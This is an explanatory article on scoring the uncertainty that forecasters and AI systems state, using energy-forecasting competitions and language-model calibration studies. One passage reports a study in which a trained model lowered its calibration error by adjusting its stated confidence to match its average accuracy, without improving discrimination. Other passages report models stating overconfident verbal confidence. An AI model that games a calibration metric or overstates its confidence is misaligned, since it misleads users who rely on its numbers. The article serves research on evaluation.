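# Whether an AI system's stated uncertainty can be trusted: scoring it, and acting on it when errors cost unequal amounts

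## What a system states when it states uncertainty

Stated uncertainty is any probability, quantile or range that a forecaster or an AI system gives along with its answer. Energy forecasters have long scored such statements, because grid operators and power traders lose money when a range is wrong. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now also attach probabilities and ranges to their answers, and people act on them. To check whether these numbers can be trusted, we need a record of past statements and outcomes, and a rule for scoring the statements against the outcomes. The rules that researchers mostly use for language models were developed for questions with a right and a wrong answer, and they work poorly for questions that ask for a quantity.

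Take one such question: how much power will a town need at seven tomorrow evening? Suppose the best single answer is 42 megawatts (MW). The uncertainty around it can take at least four forms:

- A hedging phrase: "probably about 42 MW, though a cold evening could push it up."
- Verbal confidence, which is a probability of being right that a language model writes out when asked: "42 MW, and I am 70% confident that this is within 4 MW."
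- A 90% prediction interval, meaning a lower and an upper bound that should contain the outcome with probability 0.9: 36 to 49 MW.
- A list of quantiles: 36 MW at 0.05, 37 at 0.1, 42 at 0.5, 47 at 0.9 and 49 at 0.95.

A quantile is the value below which the outcome should fall with a given probability, so the entry at 0.9 is a claim that demand has a 90% chance of staying below 47 MW. The entries at 0.05 and 0.95 are the ends of the 90% interval. Grid operators publish forecasts in this form. *Measured and forecasted total load on the Belgian grid (Historical data)*, a public dataset from the Belgian operator Elia, lists a day-ahead forecast in MW next to its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, which bound an 80% interval.

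Unlike other statements of uncertainty, a hedging phrase such as "probably" can't be checked against a record until someone gives it a number. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* by offering language models ten phrases, each with a probability range, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

A language model also produces signals that the person asking rarely sees. It writes text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token it computes a probability given everything that came before. Multiplying these along the answer gives the model's probability for that exact wording:

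p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 given token 1) × …

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Longer answers get lower products just because they have more tokens, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which here is √0.72, or about 0.85. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "42 MW" and "about 42 megawatts", also split the probability between them. Measuring the spread of repeated answers avoids that problem. Twenty answers to the same question that fall between 41 and 43 MW suggest more certainty than twenty that fall between 30 and 60 MW.

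Both signals are inconvenient to obtain. Users of commercial models often have no access to token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*, and asking twenty times takes twenty runs. Verbal confidence takes one run and works with any model, which explains much of its popularity. But it can't replace the other two signals. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, the same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbal confidence, or the reverse.

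### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

The nominal level of an interval or quantile is the probability the forecaster attaches to it, such as 90% for the range from 36 to 49 MW. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. If the forecaster issues a new 90% interval every day for 100 days and demand falls inside on 81 of them, coverage is 81%, nine points below the nominal level. A forecaster is overconfident if its intervals are too narrow, or its probabilities too extreme, to match the outcomes.

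Calibration, which energy forecasters call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Demand should exceed the 0.9 quantile on about one evening in ten, and about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration can only be judged over a long record. If demand reaches 52 MW on one evening when the 90% interval ended at 49 MW, that doesn't show the forecasts are miscalibrated, because about one evening in ten should fall outside the interval anyway.

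Calibration alone also takes little skill. A forecaster could ignore the weather report and issue the same range every day, say 25 to 60 MW, chosen because demand fell inside it on 90% of evenings in recent years. As long as the town's habits do not change, coverage will stay near 90%, but the operator will learn nothing specific to tomorrow. The range lacks sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are, whatever the outcomes. It is 35 MW wide, against 13 MW for the range from 36 to 49. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, treats calibration and sharpness as complementary requirements, since a forecast has to be both statistically reliable and informative enough to use.

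A scoring rule turns a statement and an outcome into one number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and many natural-looking rules are not. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but stating 100% gives only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Squaring the distance makes the rule proper. The expected penalty is then lowest for stating 70%, at 0.21, compared with 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

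### Ten answers scored by hand

That squared distance, averaged over N answers, is the Brier score. With p for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 or 0):

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. The other common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

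ECE = Σ (answers in bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a language model answers ten factual questions about the town's grid. It states 90% confidence in five answers and 60% in the other five, and six of the ten answers are correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
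| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, and the Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40) / 10 = 0.225. The model is overconfident in both groups. Its numbers are still useful, because an engineer with time to double-check only five answers would pick the 60% group and catch three of the four mistakes.

Suppose instead that the model had stated 60%, its average accuracy, for all ten answers. All ten then fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But the engineer no longer has any reason to check one answer before another. A third measure, AUROC, captures this loss. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the stated confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

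| Statements for the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for the first five, 0.4 for the rest | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

ECE prefers the useless constant to the useful original. The Brier score gets the order right, though by a slim margin, and gives its best mark to the last row, where the model keeps its two groups apart and also states the right number for each. (ECE has a further weakness: its value depends on how many bins the researcher draws, because a wide bin can hide an excess in one half and a shortfall in the other.)

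Training can produce something close to the constant-confidence trick in practice. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that penalized the squared distance between stated confidence and correctness. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few high values until it matched its average accuracy, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

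### What the scores show for language models

Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private four-option questions to 15 models of the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. A respondent can be much less accurate than the best models and still get a similar Brier score. A human volunteer scored 0.105 while getting only 70.5% of the questions right, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

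Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected Brier score of someone who guesses at random and states 25% every time. A perfectly calibrated model can also score worse than this, because the Brier score penalizes uncertainty even when the model states it accurately. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24. However, well-calibrated statements cannot average worse than 0.25, the score for stating 50% and being right half the time, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 has to reflect real miscalibration.

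Whether models are overconfident or underconfident depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and mostly underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists know well from people.

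The confidence values that AI systems state are coarse. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight distinct values on one dataset, and that more than half of its statements were exactly 95%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a small audit, found that two newer models, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro, stated almost the same average confidence on a 102-item chart-reading quiz (97.9 and 97.8 out of 100). However, GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84.3%.

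*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that for chatbots of the time, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, verbal confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' own token probabilities, often with about half the ECE.

Later work has made that finding look fragile. Michael and colleagues still saw a slight edge for verbal confidence in the three models where they could compare the two. But Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its verbal confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. This changed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of 20 pairings of an open model with a dataset. Token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones much less well than verbal confidence did when measured after the bare question (an AUROC of 0.568 against 0.702),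 but better than verbal confidence when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer (0.757). Much of the older disagreement may therefore be due to differences in the text researchers put before the answer when they measured token probabilities.

Verbal confidence has also changed with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. Yoon and colleagues found that these models had better-calibrated verbal confidence than ordinary models built on the same base in 33 of 36 settings. Verbal confidence can still be poorly calibrated, though. In the three open models that Wang and colleagues examined, fewer than 5% of responses came with a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also came with high confidence.

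### Questions of "how much"

The ten-answer example requires marking each answer right or wrong. An answer like "42 MW" can be marked only after someone chooses a tolerance, and that choice can decide the result. LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, demonstrates this. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables. For a tolerance of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the actual figure was 9.6%. For twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual figure was 92.0%. The same models were therefore greatly overconfident at a tolerance of one year and somewhat underconfident at twenty.

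A right-or-wrong mark also discards the size and direction of a miss. If the forecast is 42 MW and the tolerance is 4 MW, evenings at 37, 47 and 60 MW each count as one error. An operator who has prepared for 42 MW will have some idle plant at 37 and buy a little extra power at 47, but may have to cut customers off at 60. Energy forecasters therefore score the stated range itself, using pinball loss for quantiles and the interval score for intervals.

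A high-stakes user depends mostly on a forecast's tails, the unlikely outcomes at either end. An operator worried about blackouts needs a good 0.95 or 0.99 quantile and can tolerate a mediocre median. Averages over the whole record hide how good the tails are. They can also hide large differences when answers are simply right or wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports the same overall ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, but among answers at the highest confidence level, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Someone who checks every answer except those at top confidence would get very different results from the two models.

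Forecasts of extremes also have the least data to check them against. AEMO's *2024 forecast accuracy report* (2024), from Australia's electricity market operator, describes a summer when maximum demand in Queensland went above a level that the operator had given it a 10% chance of passing. The forecast may have been bad, or this may have been the one summer in ten that a good forecast allows for, and one summer is too little data to tell. Daily forecasts provide data faster, but evidence about extremes still builds up slowly. Suppose a forecaster issues a 0.99 quantile every evening, which demand should pass 1% of the time, and demand actually passes it 3% of the time. Over 100 evenings, there is still about a one-in-five chance of seeing no more than one breach, which would be consistent with a good forecast. Telling 3% from 1% with any confidence takes several hundred evenings, and more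 if cold spells make the breaches cluster.

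## The 2014 energy forecasting competition and the scoring of quantiles

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014) was a public contest in which hundreds of teams stated their uncertainty in the same format, and the organizers scored it with one formula, pinball loss. The 2012 contest had asked only for single values. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, 2022) reports that probabilistic forecasts entered mainstream research on electricity prices only with the 2014 contest, and that even in 2022 no more than 15% of papers on the subject dealt with intervals or distributions.

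### Four tracks and fifteen weeks

Hong (2014), the lead organizer, announced four tracks: electricity demand (which the industry calls load), prices, wind power and solar power. Forecasting was to last 15 weeks, with new data every week. Hong later reported that 581 people from 61 countries took part. Many of them must have entered more than one track, because the team counts for the four tracks in *Some Statistical Modeling Problems at EDF* (Goude, Nédellec and Hebrail, 2015) add up to 1,009.

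| Track | What teams forecast | Data supplied | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Demand at an unnamed US utility, for each hour of the next month | Past demand, and temperatures from 25 weather stations | 333 |
| Price | A US electricity price, for each hour of the next day | Past prices, and forecasts of demand | 250 |
| Wind | Hourly output of ten Australian wind farms | Wind-related weather data | 208 |
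| Solar | Hourly output of three Australian solar plants | Twelve weather variables | 218 |

The wind and solar descriptions come from *Efficient Deterministic Renewable Energy Forecasting Guided by Multiple-Location Weather Data* (2024). The load track has the fullest public record. According to *GEFCom2014 load forecasting data* (Hong, 2017), teams started with 69 months of hourly demand data and 117 months of temperature data. They got no weather forecasts, so they had to predict temperatures up to a month ahead before predicting demand. *Classification of load forecasting studies by forecasting problem* (2019) gives the range of the utility's load as 60 to 310 MW.

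For every hour, each team submitted 99 quantiles, at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. There were three practice rounds and twelve scored rounds. In the load track, the scored rounds covered a full year, or 8,760 hours, so each team that completed them submitted about 867,000 quantiles that the organizers could check. The price track had only twelve scored days, or 288 hours.

The organizers also supplied a benchmark for teams to beat. Haben and Giasemidis (2016) explain in *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression* that the load track's benchmark used the previous year's load as the value of all 99 quantiles. Giving every quantile the same value amounts to claiming certainty about the load.

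### Pinball loss

Write τ for the level of a quantile (0.9, say), q for the stated value and y for the outcome. The pinball loss is:

loss = τ × (y − q) if the outcome is at or above the quantile

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below it

Suppose demand turns out to be 120 MW. A 0.9 quantile forecast of 110 MW is 10 MW too low, so its penalty is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A forecast of 130 MW is 10 MW too high, so its penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1. For the 0.1 quantile the two penalties are reversed, and for the median both are 5.

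It might look as if a forecaster should play safe and state a huge 0.9 quantile. But each extra megawatt adds 0.1 to the loss in every hour when demand stays below the stated value, and with a huge quantile that is nearly every hour. A 0.9 quantile of 220 MW would cost 10 when demand is 120. The best value lies where the two risks balance, and a short calculation shows that this is the true quantile. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome is at most q, and f the corresponding density. The expected loss is

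E(q) = τ ∫ (y − q) f(y) dy over outcomes above q, plus (1 − τ) ∫ (q − y) f(y) dy over outcomes below q

Now raise q slightly. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above q, and the loss falls at rate τ. With probability F(q) it lies below, and the loss rises at rate 1 − τ. So the derivative is

E′(q) = −τ (1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ) F(q) = F(q) − τ

Setting this to zero gives F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ quantile. The derivative is negative below that point and positive above it, so the point is a minimum. Pernigo, Sen and Baroli (2024), in *Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the same argument in an appendix. Pinball loss is therefore a proper scoring rule.

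The loss also rewards sharpness. Take the two 90% ranges for the town's evening demand in the previous section, the constant one from 25 to 60 MW and the tailored one from 36 to 49. On an evening when demand is 42 MW, both contain the outcome. The ends of the constant range cost 0.05 × 17 + 0.05 × 18 = 1.75, and the ends of the tailored range cost 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 7 = 0.65. (The interval score is this same sum on a different scale.)

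### What the winners did

A forecaster can also use pinball loss to build the forecast. In quantile regression, which the econometricians Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, the forecaster fits the model separately for each quantile, choosing the parameters that give the lowest total pinball loss on past data. Many of the leading teams used a version of this method.

A team from the French utility EDF won both the load and the price tracks. *Probabilistic load and price forecasting* (Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec, 2015) describes their methods. They first tried to fit a curved relationship between inputs and demand for each quantile directly, but had numerical problems. They then used one model to estimate average demand for the given temperature and time of year, another to estimate how widely demand scatters around that average, and a linear quantile regression to turn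 those two estimates into quantiles. They forecast temperature the same way and used the result in the load forecast. For prices, they combined 13 models, with weights that depended on each model's pinball loss so far.

The second-placed price team, from Wrocław, ran quantile regression on the single-value forecasts of several models, a technique called quantile regression averaging. The runners-up in the load track, also from EDF, built their ranges by simulating temperatures and resampling the past errors of a single-value model, according to *GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting using time series and semi-parametric regression models*. Juban, Ohlsson and colleagues (2016) report in *A multiple quantile regression approach to the wind, solar, and price tracks* that one general method placed in the top five in each of those three tracks and seventh in load.

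Haben and Giasemidis, who were among the five load winners, were surprised by how well very simple methods did. Their simplest quantile regression used only a long-term trend and the time of year, and was fitted to each hour of the day on 500 days of history. It would have scored 48.7 over all twelve rounds on the competition's final scale (higher is better), against 48.5 for the more elaborate forecasts they submitted and 50.8 for the winner. They developed it only partway through the competition, so the 48.7 is a hindsight figure, but it suggests that much of the achievable gain came from fitting quantiles at all.

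### From 99 losses to one score

For each hour the organizers averaged the pinball loss over the 99 quantiles, and then averaged over hours. This average is very nearly half of an older measure, the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most x, and the bracket is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the squared term is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "will demand be at most x?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all possible thresholds.

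To see where the half comes from, cut each miss into small steps along the megawatt scale. Take a step at some x below the outcome y. The quantiles whose miss includes this step are those below x, meaning those with τ less than F(x), and each contributes at rate τ. Integrating τ from 0 to F(x) gives F(x)²/2. For a step above the outcome, the quantiles that count are those with τ greater than F(x), each contributing at rate 1 − τ, and the integral is (1 − F(x))²/2. Adding up all the steps gives

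∫ (pinball loss at τ) dτ = ½ ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx = ½ CRPS

The equality is approximate with 99 evenly spaced quantiles instead of infinitely many. Some papers also leave out the factor of 2. For instance, Pernigo and colleagues label plain averages of nine pinball losses as CRPS, so their figures are about half the CRPS computed from the definition.

The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast that claims certainty it equals the absolute error. The load benchmark, which used last year's load as its forecast, had an average pinball loss of 15.6 over the twelve rounds, according to the scores that Pernigo and colleagues reprint. That corresponds to a CRPS of about 31 MW, which is how far off last year's load was on average. The winning team's average pinball loss was 7.5, which corresponds to a CRPS of about 15 MW.

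### What a single average hides

Gaillard and colleagues won two tracks, but still listed how to measure the quality of a probabilistic forecast as an open question. One reason to doubt the average score is that the extreme quantiles barely affect it. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and a forecaster states all 99 quantiles correctly. The five lowest and five highest make up about a tenth of the quantiles but contribute only about 2.4% of the expected loss. If the forecaster puts the 0.99 quantile where the 0.95 quantile belongs, the average score gets worse by about 0.04%, which is too little to notice in a ranking. But an operator who sizes reserves by the 0.99 quantile would run short 5% of the time instead of 1%.

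*Advances in probabilistic forecasting of electricity loads and prices* (Weron, 2015) found a gap of this kind when it compared two methods on the competition's own load data. One took a single-value forecast and added the spread of its past errors, and the other read quantiles directly off eight single-value forecasts. Their average pinball losses were almost equal, at 3.22 and 3.19. On the interval score for 90% intervals, where lower is better, the first method got 56.4 and the second got 94.3, probably because the eight forecasts came from closely related models and differed less from one another than from the actual load.

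Even away from the extremes, the best method can depend on the quantile. Pernigo and colleagues compared several methods on German load in 2022, with losses as a percentage of average load:

| Quantile | Gradient boosting | Quantile forest | Kernel quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.678 | 1.585 | 1.774 |
| 0.5 | 2.782 | 3.200 | 2.787 |
| 0.9 | 1.050 | 1.264 | 1.128 |
| Average of nine | 2.434 | 2.460 | 2.265 |

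Kernel quantile regression, the paper's proposed method, has the lowest average loss, but it is best at only two of the nine quantiles, 0.3 and 0.4. Gradient boosting is best at every quantile from 0.5 upward, but a high loss at the 0.1 quantile raises its average. Gradient boosting is therefore the better choice for someone who has to guard against high demand, but anyone choosing by the averages in the bottom row would pick kernel quantile regression.

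The simplest remedy is to publish the loss for each quantile, as this table does. Another is a tail-weighted score, which multiplies each quantile's loss by a weight before averaging, for example zero below 0.9 and one from there up. The score stays proper because the true quantile minimizes each loss separately, and a positive weight doesn't move the minimum. Scoring only the hours in which demand turned out to be extreme doesn't work, because it would favor a forecaster who predicts extremes every day, whose false alarms would never count. Weighting also can't assess quantiles that a contest didn't collect. IEEE DataPort's *Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition* describes a later contest that collected only the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, so its scores don't directly test forecasts further into the tails.

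Scale also distorts the scores, because pinball loss is in megawatts or dollars and series with large values dominate any average across series. A 1% miss on a national grid carrying 30,000 MW is 300 MW, which is more than the full range of loads at the competition's US utility. Dividing by capacity solves this for power plants, and the solar data that *Ensemble Complexity in Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) still uses as a test set are already divided this way. The same problem can occur over time within a single series. In the price track, one version of Pernigo and colleagues' method had a loss of 1.0 on the first of twelve scored days and 23.3 on the last, which made up 37% of its total.

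The organizers dealt with uneven rounds by scoring relative to the benchmark:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's loss / benchmark's loss)

The final score in the load track was a weighted average of these percentages, with later rounds counting more, so the winner's 50.8 means an average improvement of about half. Percentage improvements can rank rounds differently from raw losses. The winning team's loss rose from 3.96 in the October 2011 round to 8.48 in the December round, but the benchmark's loss rose from 6.42 to 34.07, so the team's improvement increased from 38% to 75%.

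The benchmark is last year's load with no range around it, which is easy to beat, so beating it is weak evidence of a good forecast. Dividing by the benchmark's loss also makes the score slightly improper. Months that resemble the previous year have a small divisor and so count for more, which gives forecasters a small incentive to lean toward last year's figures.

The average score also barely changes when quantiles cross. Because quantile regression fits each level separately, it can produce a 0.9 quantile of 131 MW and a 0.95 quantile of 129 MW, which is impossible, since demand can't be more likely to stay below 129 than below 131. Haben and Giasemidis sorted their quantiles into ascending order before submitting them. This always improves the score when quantiles cross, because swapping two crossed values lowers their combined loss by the difference in level times the difference in value,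 whatever the outcome. Here the reduction is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 MW. Averaged over 99 quantiles, that is only about 0.001 MW, so a reader couldn't detect the crossing from the final score. A separate count of crossings is easy to make and would reveal it.

### Asking a language model for quantiles

Pinball loss needs only a stated quantile and an outcome, so it applies unchanged to a language model that answers "42 MW, with a 0.9 quantile of 47". The tester doesn't have to choose how close 42 must be to the outcome to count as right. The proof, the checks for crossing and the reasons for reporting each quantile separately also apply. A tester will probably ask for a handful of quantiles instead of 99. The average loss is then no longer close to half the CRPS, but each quantile's loss is still proper.

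Weron's comparison is also a reason for caution about sampling a model twenty times and taking quantiles of its answers, because that procedure resembles taking quantiles of eight related forecasts. If the answers share a mistake, they will cluster tightly around it, and the quantiles in the tails will be unreliable.

Differences in units are harder to handle for a chatbot, because its users ask about populations, prices, distances and delivery times, and most of these have no capacity to divide by. If a quantity is always positive, a tester can score its logarithm. The logarithm of the 0.9 quantile is the 0.9 quantile of the logarithm, so the rule stays proper. A 0.9 quantile of half the true value then incurs a loss of 0.9 × ln 2, or about 0.62, whether the question concerns a village or a country. Logarithms don't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, as electricity prices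 sometimes are. The alternative is to score answers relative to a benchmark, but a one-off question has no value from the same month last year to use as one, so the benchmark has to be another model, or people, answering the same questions.

The biggest difference is that the competition's teams had a record of similar forecasts to learn from. The load track's 8,760 hours came from one utility, under one set of customer habits. The hours weren't independent, since a cold spell raises demand for days, but a team that missed in January could reasonably expect to learn something about February. Haben and Giasemidis changed their method several times during the competition based on past rounds. An AI model's users, however, ask about a city's population, then a drug's price, then the length of a building project, and each question has one outcome.

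A tester can still pool unlike questions and count how often outcomes exceed the 0.9 quantile, but the pooled rate may not match the rate for any one kind of question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about populations and 100 about prices, and 2 of the populations and 18 of the prices exceed its 0.9 quantiles. The pooled rate is 20 out of 200, the 10% expected of a calibrated forecaster, even though the model's 0.9 quantiles are much too high for populations and too low for prices.

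## Danish wind power and the checking of intervals

The 2014 competition ranked its teams by a single score. In *On the Quality and Value of Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Generation*, Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis (2006) first checked the calibration of forecasts for a Danish wind farm, and compared scores only after all the forecasts had passed. (They also simulated what the forecasts would earn on the Dutch power market.) A single score mixes calibration with sharpness, so a bad score doesn't show which of the two is poor. It helps to know which, because a forecaster can usually repair poor calibration afterwards. If outcomes exceed the 0.9 quantile too often, raising the quantile by an amount learned from past misses will bring the frequency back toward 10%. This kind of correction doesn't help a forecaster tell which days will be hard to predict.

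*Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts* (2025) started with ensembles for onshore wind power in western Denmark, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different weather simulations. Quantiles taken directly from the ensembles were poorly calibrated, but statistical correction brought them very close to perfect calibration.

### Calibration first

Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis used three sets of single-value forecasts for the farm, labeled M1, M2 and M3, which came from research centers in Europe. Each set contained a new forecast every hour for a year, or 8,760 in all, and each forecast gave the farm's output for each of the next 43 hours. The researchers added intervals using adapted resampling, which collects 300 past errors from times with similar predicted output, draws from them repeatedly, and takes the quantiles of the result. They used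 the same procedure for all three sets, so any difference in the intervals came from the underlying forecasts.

Every hour had nine central intervals, with nominal levels from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%. A central interval leaves the same probability below its lower bound as above its upper one, so the ends of the nine intervals were the 18 quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, without the median. Each of the three sets contained about 6.8 million quantiles over the year.

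A reliability diagram summarizes such a record. For each quantile level, the tester calculates the share of outcomes that fell below the stated quantile and plots it against that level. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Good forecasts stay so close to the diagonal that the eye can't separate them, so Pinson and colleagues plotted only the deviation from it. If 48.2% of outcomes fall below the 0.5 quantile, for example, the deviation is −1.8 points, and the quantile is slightly too low.

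The deviations in their diagram ranged from −1.8 to 0.30 points. The average absolute deviation was 0.31 points for M1, 0.69 for M2 and 0.46 for M3, and the quantiles for M2 and M3 were slightly too low. The researchers judged all three sets to be well calibrated, then turned to the scores.

The shape of the curve can also show that intervals are too narrow. When they are, too many outcomes fall below the low quantiles and too few fall below the high ones, so the deviations are positive on the left of the diagram and negative on the right. These deviations can cancel to nearly zero when averaged with their signs. Pinson, Møller and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of Nonparametric Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, warn against relying on such an average, and also against checking only the coverage of an interval. A 90% interval that misses 1% of outcomes below and 9% above has perfect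 coverage, but an operator who treats its upper end as a 0.95 quantile will see outcomes exceed it 9% of the time instead of the expected 5%.

### The interval score

The second step needs a score that takes both width and misses into account. For a central interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, and an outcome y, the interval score is:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if the outcome is below the interval

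score = (u − l) if the outcome is inside it

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u) if the outcome is above it

The town's 90% interval is 36 to 49 MW, so α is 0.1 and 2/α is 20. If demand is 42 MW, the interval contains it and the score is the width, 13. If demand is 52 MW, it is 3 MW above the interval and the score is 13 + 20 × 3 = 73. The constant range of 25 to 60 MW would score 35 on both evenings. The narrower interval is therefore worse over these two evenings, with an average of 43, but much better if such misses happen only once in ten evenings, with an average of 19.

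Apart from its scale, the interval score is the sum of two pinball losses, so it is proper for the same reason. (*Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) also proves this directly.)

When the outcome is inside the interval, the losses at the two ends add up to

(α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l)

and when it is above the interval, they add up to

(α/2)(y − l) + (1 − α/2)(y − u) = (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u)

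Multiplying either line by 2/α gives the interval score, and the case below the interval works the same way. On the evening with 52 MW, the two losses are 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 and 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. Their sum is 3.65, and 20 times that is 73.

The scale matters when a tester combines several intervals, because 2/α is 20 for a 90% interval but only 4 for a 50% interval. Multiplying each interval score by α/2 before adding them cancels this factor. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recommended the resulting weighted interval score for epidemics. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on AI systems that forecast future events, uses it for numerical questions, with seven quantiles per answer. Its version adds three weighted interval scores to half the absolute error of the median and divides the sum by 3.5. The result is exactly twice the average pinball loss of the seven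 quantiles.

### Why the better-calibrated forecasts scored worse

The score in the 2006 study is the sum of the 18 pinball losses multiplied by −4, so a higher score is better. Power output is expressed as a fraction of the farm's capacity.

| Forecasts | Average absolute deviation (points) | Score | Average pinball loss (% of capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.31 | −2.63 | 3.65 |
| M2 | 0.69 | −2.69 | 3.74 |
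| M3 | 0.46 | slightly below M2 | slightly above M2 |

M1 did best on both measures, though not at every forecast horizon. M3 was better calibrated than M2 but scored slightly worse, which Pinson and colleagues attribute to M2's narrower intervals.

This is less surprising than it looks, because pinball loss is almost flat near the true quantile, so a small calibration error raises it very little. Suppose output were spread evenly between zero and full capacity and a quantile were 0.7 percentage points of probability too low. The quantile would then be too low by 0.7% of capacity, and the expected loss would rise by only 0.7% × 0.007 / 2, or about 0.0025% of capacity. The gap between M1 and M2 is about 0.09% of capacity, more than thirty times as much. Intervals that are too wide, however, add to the loss in every hour.

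A tester can also measure the two effects separately. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) splits the average loss into three parts:

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the loss from stating the best single quantile every time. Miscalibration is the loss that recalibrating the forecasts would remove, and discrimination is how much less the recalibrated forecasts lose than that single quantile. Comparing these components for M2 and M3 would show directly whether better discrimination outweighed worse calibration.

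Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis used "sharpness" for the average width of the intervals and "resolution" for how much the width varies with the situation, measured by its standard deviation. Many forecasters use the two words interchangeably. Suppose one forecaster always gives the town's operator an interval 13 MW wide, while another gives 8 MW on settled days and 18 MW on an equal number of days when a cold front may arrive. Their sharpness is the same, but only the second forecaster helps the operator decide when to hold extra reserves.

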